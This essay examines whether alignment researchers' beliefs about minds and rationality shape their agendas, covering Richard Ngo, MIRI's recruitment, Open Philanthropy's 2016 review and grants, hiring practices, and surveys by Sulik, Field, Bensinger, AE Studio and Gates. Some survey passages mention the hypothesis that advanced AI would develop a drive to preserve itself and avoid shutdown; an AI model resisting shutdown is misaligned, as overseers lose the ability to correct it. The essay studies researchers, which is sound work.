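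The serious alternative explanation for his move to agent foundations is his opinion of how alignment researchers have behaved. He says he made the move because of considerations like those in his 2026 series of essays, and most of that series is about conduct. In *What just happened?* he argues that researchers used speculative reasoning about consequences to justify building more powerful AI, and that the community was too afraid of influential people to object. He includes himself in this criticism. He recently found that he had once voted strongly against a post criticizing the field's silence about AI companies, apparently because he was scared of alienating OpenAI, and he was horrified by how "sycophantic" he had been.

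He also lists four strategies that he thinks repeat the old mistakes, and *did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes the list: trying to make the US government take general AI much more seriously, doing alignment research that closely resembles capabilities research, trusting Anthropic too much, and sacrificing clear thinking about politics to conform. Someone could agree with all four criticisms and still think intelligence is a hopeless mess.

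But these criticisms are only reasons to leave. Someone who accepted them could have campaigned for a pause or left the field instead of turning to agent foundations. Ngo's argument for the agenda is that scientific theories can apply far beyond the cases tested, and that agent foundations is the only part of alignment that consistently looks for such theories. He therefore considers it the only part that is reliably good to promote. This argument works only if such a theory exists. With his 2018 beliefs, he could have come to the same conclusion about the companies and still seen little point in MIRI's mathematics.

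The order of events is less clear for Ngo than for Turner. In his comment endorsing realism, Ngo describes a change "over the last few years" but does not say whether it came before he switched agendas. Two years of working on a theory could easily have strengthened his belief that one exists. His disillusionment may also have made him more willing to listen to people he had once disagreed with. I think the change of belief was probably necessary for his choice of agenda, and that his judgment of the field explains why he was looking for a new one.

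One later decision supports this. In 2026 Ngo accepted a job in agent foundations at Resolution, a new alignment organization that soon withdrew the offer. He said a major attraction was that Resolution took seriously the idea that deep theories of intelligence are waiting to be discovered. He also said he had made a significant mistake by accepting without thinking harder about the harm that large alignment organizations have done. In this case, at least, his belief about intelligence influenced him more than his distrust of the field.

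## How organizations and funders selected people by worldview

Ngo chose Resolution partly for its beliefs, but employers and funders make choices too. These can produce a match between beliefs and agendas even if no researcher ever picks an agenda because of a belief. This can happen in at least three ways:

- An organization asks candidates what they believe and prefers those who agree with it.
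- It recruits in places where its beliefs are common, and may never need to ask.
- A funder pays for work that fits its own view, so people with other views find fewer jobs.

Recruiting where a belief is common can greatly increase the number of hires who hold it. Suppose one mathematician in ten thinks intelligence has a simple theory, but half of the mathematicians who read a certain blog think so. An organization that hires 20 mathematicians at random can expect two believers. If it hires 20 mathematicians who read the blog and judges them only on their mathematics, it can expect ten.

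### MIRI and its readers

Much of MIRI's recruitment worked through Yudkowsky's writing. He wrote hundreds of essays on reasoning in the late 2000s, and from 2010 to 2015 he published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel in which Harry applies scientific thinking to magic. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many of the most prominent alignment researchers say that this novel and his writings on AI risk helped them decide to join the field. Ngo thinks the novel was much better than appeals to famous people at finding people who could think clearly about alignment.

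Ngo traces the audience's early members to economics blogs and to mailing lists about transhumanism, the hope of using technology to go beyond human limits. One longtime participant has described the community as people interested in how minds work through computation. Computationalism and respect for expected utility were therefore probably common among MIRI's potential recruits before it interviewed anyone.

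MIRI also helped create places where it could meet such people. Open Philanthropy noted in 2016 that MIRI had given substantial early support to the Center for Applied Rationality and to SPARC, a summer program for mathematically talented high school students. MIRI also held research workshops, where it could watch people work on its problems for several days before offering anyone a job. Such workshops can also change what people believe.

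MIRI once described its ideal researcher as someone who could think about thorny philosophical problems and break off parts to formalize mathematically. This description doesn't require any particular belief, but a person who doubts that vague questions about reasoning have mathematical answers is unlikely to spend years practicing the skill.

People who left MIRI have said more about fitting in than about interviews. Vladimir Slepnev, who found too little mathematics and too many emails there, fits Schneider's model, in which organizations lose their misfits. According to Open Philanthropy, Jessica Taylor was the only member of MIRI's staff in 2016 with much hands-on experience of machine learning. Open Philanthropy considered the staff's lack of such experience a problem.

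### Karnofsky and AI as a tool

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, was the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with limited money and time. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, first heard MIRI's arguments in 2007 and did not take them seriously for years.

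One of Karnofsky's reasons was his belief that a very capable AI could be a tool rather than an agent. In 2012 he argued that MIRI had neglected this distinction. Google Maps is a tool because it displays the best route and the driver can ignore it, whereas an agent would work out the route and start driving. A very capable tool would calculate the best action for some purpose and explain its answer instead of carrying it out. If AI could work this way, people would have less need for a theory of how to give an agent safe goals. A weak point in this argument is that nobody could check a plan for running an economy as quickly as a driver can check a route.

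The tool view is a good example of a funder's philosophical prior. Karnofsky published it three years before Open Philanthropy made its first AI safety grant, and it contradicts one of the ideas on Ngo's 2018 list, that general AI will very likely be an agent. But Karnofsky later recalled that he had put even more weight on MIRI's lack of impressive endorsements from relevant experts, which he called "the most important data point about" the organization. He changed his mind about the risk after prestigious people, including some machine learning researchers, praised Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

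### The 2016 review of MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It asked MIRI for five of its best recent results, preferring work by newer staff because the money would pay for more people like them. Four concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of how confident to be in a mathematical statement that would take too long to prove or refute, such as the claim that a particular very distant digit of pi is a 7. The fifth was about how a computer system can reason reliably about computations like its own.

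The reviewers included Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, all technical advisors to Open Philanthropy. Two of them read each paper. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. The staff and advisors then met for a day to compare their impressions.

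They found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was one paper that its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy summarized the total output as roughly what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisors generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems was crucial. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

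MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. If that was right, the poor reviews are weak evidence against the research, but outsiders also had almost no way to find out whether MIRI deserved the money.

The choice of reviewers may have affected the result. Christiano, Amodei and Olah were all working on learning systems or neural networks, so they had presumably already judged this a better use of their time than MIRI's agenda. Open Philanthropy also said its intuition was that safety research is most effective when closely tied to cutting-edge machine learning. Still, Christiano, who had written papers with MIRI, was the most optimistic of the four advisors, and the outside academics were mostly unimpressed too.

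Open Philanthropy declined to give MIRI the larger amount but gave it $500,000, because it thought its own assessment might be wrong and wanted to recognize MIRI's early work in explaining the alignment problem. It also gave the money partly because MIRI's views differed from its own. It considered MIRI unusually pessimistic about whether standard safety methods would work, and thought the field should include some people with that view. Shared moral aims also counted in MIRI's favor. Open Philanthropy called it "particularly well-aligned with our values", especially on effective altruism.

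### Dewey's ten percent

Dewey explained his own reasoning in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work* (2017). He described MIRI's work as an attempt to give a complete and principled account of how an AI should reason and decide, leaving efficiency aside. The result might look like a corrected version of AIXI.

Dewey agreed with MIRI about a lot. He found AIXI unsatisfying for most or all of the same reasons, and thought some design mistakes in an advanced AI would be catastrophic. He also admired basic science, which has often uncovered important truths nobody could have predicted. He still reached a low estimate, in three steps.

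1. He doubted that the theory would describe the first advanced AI systems. He knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete description of this kind to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. Two accomplished researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he thought this was a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI was hoping for.
2. Few AI researchers were enthusiastic about the work, including those who cared about alignment. Together with his first doubt, this left about a 20 percent chance that a mature version of the theory would help significantly if people did little other alignment research.
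3. He expected other research to succeed without it. He especially liked the idea of training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, which he took largely from Christiano. This lowered his estimate to about 10 percent.

He would not go as low as 1 percent, because MIRI's researchers were thoughtful and disagreed with him.

The first step is close to skepticism about what Ngo would call "realism about rationality" a year later. Dewey thought such a theory probably wouldn't apply to systems like neural networks, but he didn't claim that none exists. He recorded the belief, his confidence in it and his funding recommendation in the same document, which makes the link between philosophy and agenda clearer in his case than in most researchers' careers.

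Nate Soares replied in the comments with an example from the programming language C. In the early 1970s, its designers chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and this small decision still causes security flaws. Soares thought basic theory could help people avoid similar mistakes early in the design of an AI. Another commenter worried that Christiano's approach looked better than MIRI's only because fewer people had criticized it. Christiano answered that his approach was more concrete and therefore easier to criticize, and that MIRI would run into many of the same problems.

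### Did the money follow prestige?

Ngo gives a less flattering explanation of these decisions. He argues that Karnofsky dismissed the risk for eight years because MIRI lacked prestige, then made a similar mistake by giving most of the money to prestigious institutions. In his view, MIRI had been right early about something important, which was a strong reason to fund it generously.

The grants do differ greatly in size, although less so when one takes into account how many years each had to cover.

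| Recipient | Total | Period | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2016 | $0.5 million | 1 year | $0.5 million |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016 | $5.6 million | 5 years | $1.1 million |
| OpenAI, 2017 | $30 million | 3 years | $10 million |
| MIRI, 2017 | $3.75 million | 3 years | $1.25 million |
| MIRI, 2020 | $7.7 million | 2 years | $3.9 million |

The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. Ngo says Russell received ten times as much as MIRI. That is correct for the totals, but he received only about twice as much per year. MIRI's 2017 grant was worth nearly as much per year as Open Philanthropy had refused in 2016. It came after a respected machine learning researcher reviewed MIRI's work on logical uncertainty very favorably. MIRI also received more than $2 million in 2019.

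Ngo also says the 2016 grant was to a significant extent a payment for taking part in the review. Open Philanthropy gave this as a reason but said it would not justify the full amount. It expected to give similar sums to good academic researchers, though not to the very best.

Other evidence supports Ngo. Dewey thought that most of the value of his grants came from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and the risks. MIRI's theory was less useful for that because few AI researchers liked it. As Ngo points out, this let AI researchers, most of whom did not yet take general AI seriously, influence which research on it was funded.

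Dewey did not always defer to experts. He thought MIRI's decision theory was good philosophy even though few professional philosophers had taken it up, and he blamed their lack of interest on social dynamics and poor communication. He had talked to a few philosophers who had studied the work carefully, but he had found no comparable support among AI researchers for the rest of MIRI's theory. Another of his reasons to give was that other funders were unlikely to support MIRI's research. Prestige probably affected the size of the grants, but Dewey's technical doubts seem to have been genuine.

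Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI also involved a partnership and personal ties, which prestige and philosophy do not account for. Open Philanthropy expected to benefit mainly from the partnership, which gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board. It also disclosed that two OpenAI employees, Amodei and Christiano, were its technical advisors and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties do not show that the grant was a favor. But two of the people who judged MIRI's work were close to the funder and worked for its largest grantee in the field, which makes it very hard to separate the influence of agreement from that of friendship.

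In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky recalls OpenPhil staff telling him that reports by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith represented the kind of worldview that would determine MIRI's chances of funding. Cotra's median estimate was that general AI was about 30 years away. Carlsmith estimated the risk from power-seeking AI at about 5 percent by multiplying the probabilities of several steps that would all have to happen, a method Yudkowsky considers fallacious.

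If he remembers correctly, this is a clear case of a funder selecting by worldview. But he is recalling a private conversation with a funder he thinks was badly wrong, and he invites people in his title to contradict him. The beliefs at issue were also forecasts rather than philosophical priors.

### Who got hired

In *What just happened?*, Ngo recalls that DeepMind's early safety team had trouble recruiting because it took general AI so seriously, and mainly hired people without traditional machine learning backgrounds. The team Shane Legg had set up to build general AI also consisted mostly of engineers, because few research scientists wanted to work on that goal. Ngo says most researchers he met at DeepMind in 2018 still considered the company's mission statement about general AI an eccentricity.

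If these people had no training in machine learning, it cannot have led them to alignment, which weakens one of the usual rival explanations. Their beliefs about general AI probably made them more willing to join than better qualified candidates were. But a safety job may also have been the easiest way into DeepMind for someone with an unusual background.

Anthropic's application form has asked candidates to explain in a few hundred words why they want to work there. An answer could reveal a lot about how someone thinks about AI, but the question doesn't require any particular view. Richard Ngo has written that the company is now implicitly the cultural, financial and leadership center of effective altruism. If he is right, Anthropic could easily end up with like-minded staff just by hiring people its employees know.

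Training programs have become an important way into the field. Applications to the mentoring program MATS grew about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer reports that the program's admission rate is nearly as low as Harvard's. With so many applicants, a mentor must reject capable people, so even a slight preference for those who share the mentor's views could decide who gets in. Some mentors select largely by testing skill. Neel Nanda, for example, has asked applicants to spend many hours on a small interpretability problem and write up what they found. Such a test can also select by worldview, because people who think these problems are pointless are unlikely to apply.

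Resolution made a different kind of selection when it withdrew its job offer to Ngo in 2026. By his account, he had signed the offer and then told the organization about a course he planned to run, which covered contentious claims about race and gender. Two of its leaders told him they wanted to withdraw the offer. Geoffrey Irving was more concerned about Ngo's political posts on social media, and worried that academics new to alignment might not want to join. Irving told him that equivalent left-wing posts would have led to the same decision.

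Ngo thinks Resolution was wrong to do this, though he credits it for making the offer despite knowing he was controversial. Some commenters defended Resolution, arguing that it could value his research and still expect to lose other good people by hiring him. The case is not evidence about philosophical priors, since Ngo and Resolution agreed that deep theories of intelligence were worth looking for.

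### A field that trains its own members

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the field forms and keeps its beliefs by examining its web forums and career advice, AI forecasts, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, the long-term future, and existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The community's recruiting and research reinforce each other.

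Their paper opens with an imagined computer science student who wants to know whether the technology she is learning to build is ethical. She joins a student group that reads *Superintelligence*, then finds forums about doing the most good. She takes a job building language models and reads safety papers from the forums in her spare time. At each stage she meets people and texts that support the same beliefs, though nobody ever tests hers.

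The study shows how such a path could work, but it did not measure what people believed before and after they joined, so it cannot separate selection from influence. A member of the effective altruism movement has described a similar loop, in which people who feel great urgency about AI join the field, become senior, set research agendas and award grants, and newcomers then adopt their outlook. That writer admitted to relying on "vibes", and a commenter who knew researchers outside the movement said the description didn't fit those researchers.

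Prize competitions can also work against this loop. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a large new funder of AI safety, offered up to $1.5 million for an argument that would greatly change its estimates about AI. The fund collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it before awarding the prize.

The publication Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that money and friendship closely connect people in the field. Coefficient Giving has spent more than $205 million since January 2024 on helping people prepare for transformative AI. A small circle of donors with similar views also pays for much of the training of new researchers. In the San Francisco Bay Area, many researchers work together, live together and date each other. Dan Hendrycks has blamed the popularity of mechanistic interpretability on the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated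 with them. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe point to practical incentives, such as students' need for advisors and funders' need for grant recipients.

Outsiders can find it hard to be heard. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, people have to earn the trust of existing members, and the moderators say that working on alignment professionally isn't enough. David Krueger, a machine learning professor, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in academic venues. One common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

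### The case for shared premises

Organizations have good reasons to work with people who already agree with them. Alex Altair, who recently chose members for Dovetail, a new research team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take someone he already knows than to vet "a random person from the internet". A small team may have no one to spare for weeks of interviews. People who expect very powerful AI within a few years also want to move quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, complained that even a fast academic conference takes about three months to publish a paper.

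Shared premises can also improve the research. Ngo admires how the early LessWrong community thoroughly absorbed simple ideas and built new ones from them. People who had to defend the possibility of general AI in every conversation could hardly have worked out what might follow from it. A team trying to repair AIXI would make little progress if half its members rejected the idea of an ideal agent.

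These reasons are more convincing for a small team than for a large funder. A stranger whom Altair turns down might do good work elsewhere, but if Coefficient Giving turns down a whole line of research, the people who wanted to pursue it may have no other funder to ask. That concern was one of Open Philanthropy's own reasons for funding MIRI in 2016.

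## What surveys and interviews show about beliefs and research choices

The researchers described so far left unusually full records, and their careers may not be typical. Surveys can include people who never wrote about how they chose their work. The largest relevant survey is of psychologists, who, like alignment researchers, disagree about whether the mind resembles a computer and how rational people are.

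### Psychologists' beliefs and what they study

Sulik, Rim and colleagues (2025), in *Differences in psychologists’ cognitive traits are associated with scientific divides*, surveyed 7,973 researchers in psychology and related fields. Respondents used a 0–100 slider to give their positions on 16 disputed themes, such as whether human thought would be unrecognizable without language. They also completed questionnaires about their ways of thinking and listed their research areas, topics and methods. Most let the team link their answers to their publications.

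Two of the themes resemble beliefs that alignment researchers argue about. One was whether rational self-interest is a good model of human behavior, and the other was whether computers are a useful analogy for studying cognition. Psychologists who accepted one tended to accept the other, and the two were the strongest members of a group of correlated themes that the team labeled "logical". This suggests that computationalism and respect for idealized rationality may often go together. But the themes match these beliefs only loosely. A psychologist can find the computer a helpful analogy without believing that the right program would be conscious. Someone can also think people are hopelessly irrational and still believe in a perfect standard of rationality, as Yudkowsky does.

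Tolerance of ambiguity was linked to more themes than any other trait. It is roughly how much a person enjoys problems without clear cues or a definite solution. Psychologists with more of it were less likely to accept rational self-interest (β = −0.181) or the computer analogy (β = −0.132).

A coefficient of −0.181 is small. A psychologist one standard deviation above average in tolerance of ambiguity will, on average, be 0.181 standard deviations below average in agreement. The answers about rational self-interest had a standard deviation of 24.3 points, so the difference is about 4 points on the 100-point slider. The square of the coefficient is the share of the variation in answers associated with the trait, which is about 3 percent here and 2 percent for the computer analogy. If you picked two psychologists at random and guessed that the less tolerant one had more faith in rational self-interest,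 you would be right about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

Those two coefficients take no account of what the psychologists study. To allow for that, Sulik and colleagues compared about 24 million pairs of respondents and asked whether people with similar traits also had similar views, given how similar their areas, topics and methods were. They did, with a coefficient of 0.022. The figure was 0.046 for similar methods and 0.026 for similar areas, so traits mattered about half as much as methods. (These numbers describe similarity between pairs, so one can't compare them directly with −0.181.)

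The links between beliefs and methods are more relevant to alignment. In an analysis that also included research area, gender and visual imagery, psychologists who were one standard deviation more convinced of the value of mathematical models had about 1.9 times the odds of using them. That is the difference between a 20 percent and a 32 percent chance, for example. The association is fairly strong, but it may arise partly because people who spend years building models come to value them.

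Psychologists who scan brains rated the social environment about half a standard deviation less important than others did. Groups are hard to study in a scanner, but that practical problem is no reason to think social life matters less. Perhaps people who dislike social explanations choose to work with scanners, or perhaps years of that work make social explanations seem less interesting.

The publication records allow a stricter check because they don't depend on what people say about their own work. The team tested how well each kind of similarity between two researchers predicted similar co-authors, titles and abstracts, and citations, holding the other kinds constant.

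| Similarity in | Co-authors | Titles and abstracts | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research area | 0.122 | 0.097 | 0.299 |
| Methods | 0.099 | 0.084 | 0.267 |
| Topics | 0.039 | 0.048 | 0.110 |
| Views on the 16 themes | 0.015 | 0.017 | 0.034 |
| Cognitive traits | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.003 |

Psychologists with similar views cite somewhat more similar work, even after controlling for how close they are in area, methods and topics. But the coefficient for area is about nine times as large. If alignment is like psychology, a researcher's training and colleagues would predict their papers much better than their philosophy would. This comparison may understate the influence of beliefs, however. If people chose their area because of their views, holding area constant removes part of that influence.

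None of this shows that beliefs or traits cause research choices. The psychologists answered every question at about the same time, usually long after they had chosen their field. Training might change how much ambiguity a person tolerates, and a supervisor might influence both a student's views and methods. The team wrote to 278,692 addresses and got completed surveys from only about 3 percent of them, and the people who answered had published more than those who didn't.

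An earlier study that covered fields from physics to sociology found correlations of 0.28 to 0.38 between personality and similar theoretical commitments. The team reasonably defends its own small effects by arguing that correlations should be weaker among psychologists, who differ less from each other than physicists do from sociologists. The same reasoning applies to alignment researchers, who are probably more alike than psychologists.

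### Differences by profession and employer

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed AI researchers about beliefs closer to the ones in dispute. Field analyzed answers from 111 people, most of them academics, who made up about 10 percent of those who received the survey. Their beliefs formed two clusters, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". People in the first cluster tended to think that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. Those in the second expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. This resembles the distinction Karnofsky drew in 2012, which evidently still divides people who work on AI.

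The table gives average agreement with four of Field's statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce general AI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
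| Some AIs may have welfare that matters morally | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |

Safety researchers believed in existing methods more strongly than the academics did (first row), and that belief is the premise of prosaic alignment. But the safety group was tiny. It probably had seven people, since all nine of its averages are multiples of one-seventh (3.57 is 25/7, for example). Most of the safety researchers had also come through a single fellowship program in Cambridge, so the averages may reflect whom that program admitted or what it taught. We can't tell from them whether people who study agents believe different things from those who study neural networks.

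Field suggests that skepticism about risk may come partly from unfamiliarity with safety research. Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety research, which could also explain the gap. Field also randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings and found no clear change in their beliefs. Only 87 people remained at that stage, about 22 per reading, so the experiment could have detected only a large change.

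In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI ran one of the few surveys that record respondents' employers, and he reported the results in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*. He invited about 117 people who worked on long-term risk from AI, at organizations including MIRI, OpenAI and Open Philanthropy, and 44 replied. The median estimate was 20 percent for the chance that too little technical safety research would make the future drastically worse than it could have been, and 30 percent for the chance that AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended would do so.

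Respondents from MIRI gave much higher estimates of the danger than most other respondents. That fits the idea that organizations differ in worldview, but only 27 respondents named an employer, and only five of those worked at MIRI. Bensinger also didn't ask about minds or rationality, and the answers don't show whether the pessimists at MIRI were already pessimistic when they joined.

In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at five leading organizations would put more than a 10 percent chance on a claim very similar to one in his later survey. In the survey, 11 of the 19 researchers from those organizations (58 percent) did. Opinion may have shifted in the meantime, but even people in the field can misjudge what their colleagues believe.

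Researchers' views about evidence also seem to go along with the kind of work they do. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Technical researchers tended to value studies of human subjects less than researchers from other backgrounds did, and they collaborated less across disciplines. Bo and colleagues attribute much of the difference to incompatible ideas about knowledge and to unfamiliarity with the methods. But the barriers that affected people most were time, money and access to participants, so a researcher who never runs human studies may simply lack the resources.

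### What alignment researchers prefer, and why

In 2024 the technology company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, mostly recruited through posts on online forums. According to the company's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, respondents were most enthusiastic about interpretability and about evaluations, which test what AI models can and will do, and least enthusiastic about theoretical work. The respondents who named their employers came from about two dozen organizations, not including MIRI or the Alignment Research Center, so the survey may have missed many of the people who like theory most.

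AE Studio gave the respondents standard questionnaires about personality and moral values. It then trained a statistical model on their scores, and the model predicted their positions on alignment questions better than chance. How much a person valued liberty was the best predictor of whether they supported a pause in AI development. This is evidence that temperament and opinion are connected among alignment researchers too, though a model that does better than chance can still make many wrong predictions.

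In AE Studio's survey, people who preferred a smaller sum of money now to a larger sum later were slightly more likely to support theoretical work (r = 0.19, p = 0.03). AE Studio suggests that people who care less about the future feel less urgency about alignment, and so are more willing to back research with no immediate use. The opposite result would be just as easy to explain, since theory takes longer to become useful and should therefore appeal to patient people. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about 3 times in 100. Because AE Studio explored many questions and traits, it could expect to find some correlations like this even if none were real.

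The researchers predicted their community's ranking of research directions very accurately. They did worse on timelines, since most did not expect general AI within five years but thought most of their colleagues did. A newcomer who wanted to fit in would therefore have known which research was popular but might have copied a belief about timelines that most researchers didn't hold.

AE Studio thinks evaluations and interpretability are popular because they offer quick, measurable and prestigious progress. This is a plausible alternative to any philosophical explanation, but AE Studio works on neglected approaches and so has an interest in believing that the popular ones are popular for reasons other than merit. *Expert Survey* (2025) reports ratings of 105 areas of AI reliability and security for importance and tractability, but ratings alone can't show which explanation is right, because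 a high rating doesn't reveal the belief behind it.

Interviews record researchers' reasons better than surveys do. The research organization FAR AI published *Big Picture AI Safety*, based on 17 interviews with safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Six experts were enthusiastic about mechanistic interpretability, and four preferred tests of a model's outward behavior. Nine thought the field had relied too much on abstract arguments, and two of them criticized MIRI's use of idealized models such as AIXI. The interviewer approached people at MIRI, but none was available.

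Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's earlier work by saying that there had been no highly capable general models to experiment on, so theory was the best anyone could do. He did not appeal to any belief about rationality. Now that such models existed, he thought the best work was all empirical. Jan Leike gave a similar account of his own move from AIXI to experiments. In both cases, the available technology explains the choice of method at least as well as a philosophical prior does.

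Holly Elmore, who favors public campaigning, suspected that many people had wanted the solution to be technical because they could then save the world by doing work they enjoyed. Four of the 17 said people in the field did not think enough for themselves. One of them, Ole Jorgensen, thought that many were probably deferring to others without realizing it. If so, researchers who are asked for their reasons will often give reasons they took from other people.

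The interviews also record Richard Ngo's views from shortly before or around the time he took up agent foundations. He said it was "almost axiomatic that understanding things helps", and that people should study the values of AI systems in a fundamental and universal way. But his example of good research was Epoch AI, an organization that studies trends in AI, rather than work on the mathematics of ideal agents. He evidently wanted deeper science by then, though the interview doesn't show that he already expected a simple theory of intelligence.

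### Who becomes interested in alignment

Vael Gates tried to find out what predicts interest in alignment among AI researchers, almost none of whom worked on it yet. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each and presented two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and the second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Gates counted people as sympathetic if they thought both arguments were valid.

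In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates reports that researchers at higher-ranked universities were more often sympathetic to alignment, with a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people. Few researchers were concerned unless they believed that general AI would someday exist. Age made little difference, nor did working in a university rather than a company. The results for AI subfields were so chaotic that Gates did not trust most of them.

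Sympathy for alignment did little to predict whether people would work on it. Of the 55 people Gates asked, 35 said no, 13 expressed some interest and 3 already worked on it. Gates came to suspect that they had taken the question as a practical one, about whether they were free to take on a project and whether there was one close to their existing work. If so, a computer vision researcher might accept every argument and still decline because nobody had shown them an alignment problem about images.

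This supports the view that training and skills steer people more than beliefs do, but Gates's method may have made the evidence look stronger than it is. Gates tended not to ask people the question if they had rejected the arguments, to avoid annoying them. If most of them would have said no, leaving them out hid much of the connection between belief and willingness.

Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees five or six months later, and 82 replied. Forty-two said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 12 said it had led them to do anything new at work. None of the 12 had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview. These are brief self-reports, and a few months is a short time to change direction. Still, they suggest that people often change their beliefs without changing their research, which makes Turner's and Ngo's moves look less typical.

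### A study that could test the claim

No published survey appears to have recorded alignment researchers' philosophical beliefs before they chose an agenda and then tracked which one they chose. The best time to run such a survey would be when people apply to training programs such as MATS, because many applicants have not yet settled on a problem.

1. Every applicant answers questions about computation, the self and rationality before choosing a mentor. Ngo's nine ideas from 2018 would be a good start. Some questions should not mention AI at all, such as whether a person with circular preferences is making a mistake, so that applicants can't just repeat the slogans of an agenda they have heard of.
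2. They also report their degree, mathematical and programming skills, existing contacts in the field, need for a salary, and expectations about when general AI will arrive.
3. Nobody who selects applicants sees the answers about philosophy. Otherwise people would write what they thought a mentor wanted to read.
4. The researchers contact everyone once a year for at least five years, including the people whom the programs rejected, and ask the same questions again along with what each person now works on.

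The main analysis would estimate something like

log odds of choosing agent foundations = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × belief + *b*₂ × training + *b*₃ × timelines + *b*₄ × contacts.

If *b*₁ stays clearly above zero once the other terms are included, belief predicts the choice even among people with similar training, timelines and contacts. If it shrinks to nearly zero, the belief was mostly a sign of something else, such as a mathematics degree. The yearly answers would show whether people change their beliefs before or after they change agendas.

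Such a study would need hundreds of participants. If 10 percent of believers in a simple theory of rationality eventually chose agent foundations and 5 percent of doubters did, the study would need about 435 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Detecting a correlation as weak as the one between tolerance of ambiguity and the computer analogy would take about 450 people in total. AE Studio's 125 respondents were far too few for either. Popular training programs could probably supply enough applicants over a few years, and Gates's response rate suggests that people will answer a short email months later.

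Following people over time still wouldn't prove that their beliefs caused their research choices, because an unmeasured trait, such as a taste for elegance, could produce both. Two experiments would help. Programs could admit some borderline applicants by lottery and later compare the beliefs of those admitted and those rejected, to measure how much membership changes people. Mentors could also rate invented applications that differ only in a paragraph about the nature of intelligence. If they preferred applicants who agreed with them, that would be direct evidence that they select by worldview.

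A cheaper study could start now, using old application essays to training programs and forum posts that people wrote before they entered the field. Readers who did not know the writers' later careers could score these texts for beliefs about minds and rationality, and someone else could then look up those careers. The scores would be rough, and the study would miss people who wrote nothing about philosophy. But the texts would show what people believed before they chose an agenda, without relying on their memories.

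## Whether the range of problems narrowed

When organizations and funders favor people who share their views, a field can end up working on fewer problems, even if the list of agendas gets longer. Suppose 100 researchers divide evenly among ten agendas. The chance that two of them, picked at random, work on the same agenda is 9 percent. If the field later has twelve agendas, but 89 people work on one of them and one person works on each of the others, the work is far more concentrated, and the chance rises to 79 percent.

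### Counts of texts, agendas and people

Kirchner and colleagues (2022) collected writing on alignment for *Researching Alignment Research* and used software to group similar texts. They found that the field was growing quickly, with several subfields emerging in parallel. The largest of their five groups, with 988 texts, was alignment foundations, where the field began. The choice of five groups was partly subjective. Counting texts can also mislead, since a few people who post every idea online can produce more texts than a large team that publishes two papers a year.

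Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates how many people work on many of its roughly 70 agendas. The largest, "iterative alignment", has more than 500 full-time researchers. It means adjusting a model's behavior by training on its outputs, as RLHF does. Reverse-engineering neural networks has 100 to 200, and Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda has three. Most other theoretical agendas have between one and ten. The eight theoretical agendas with an estimate total between 14 and 73 people, or fewer if some people are counted under more than one.

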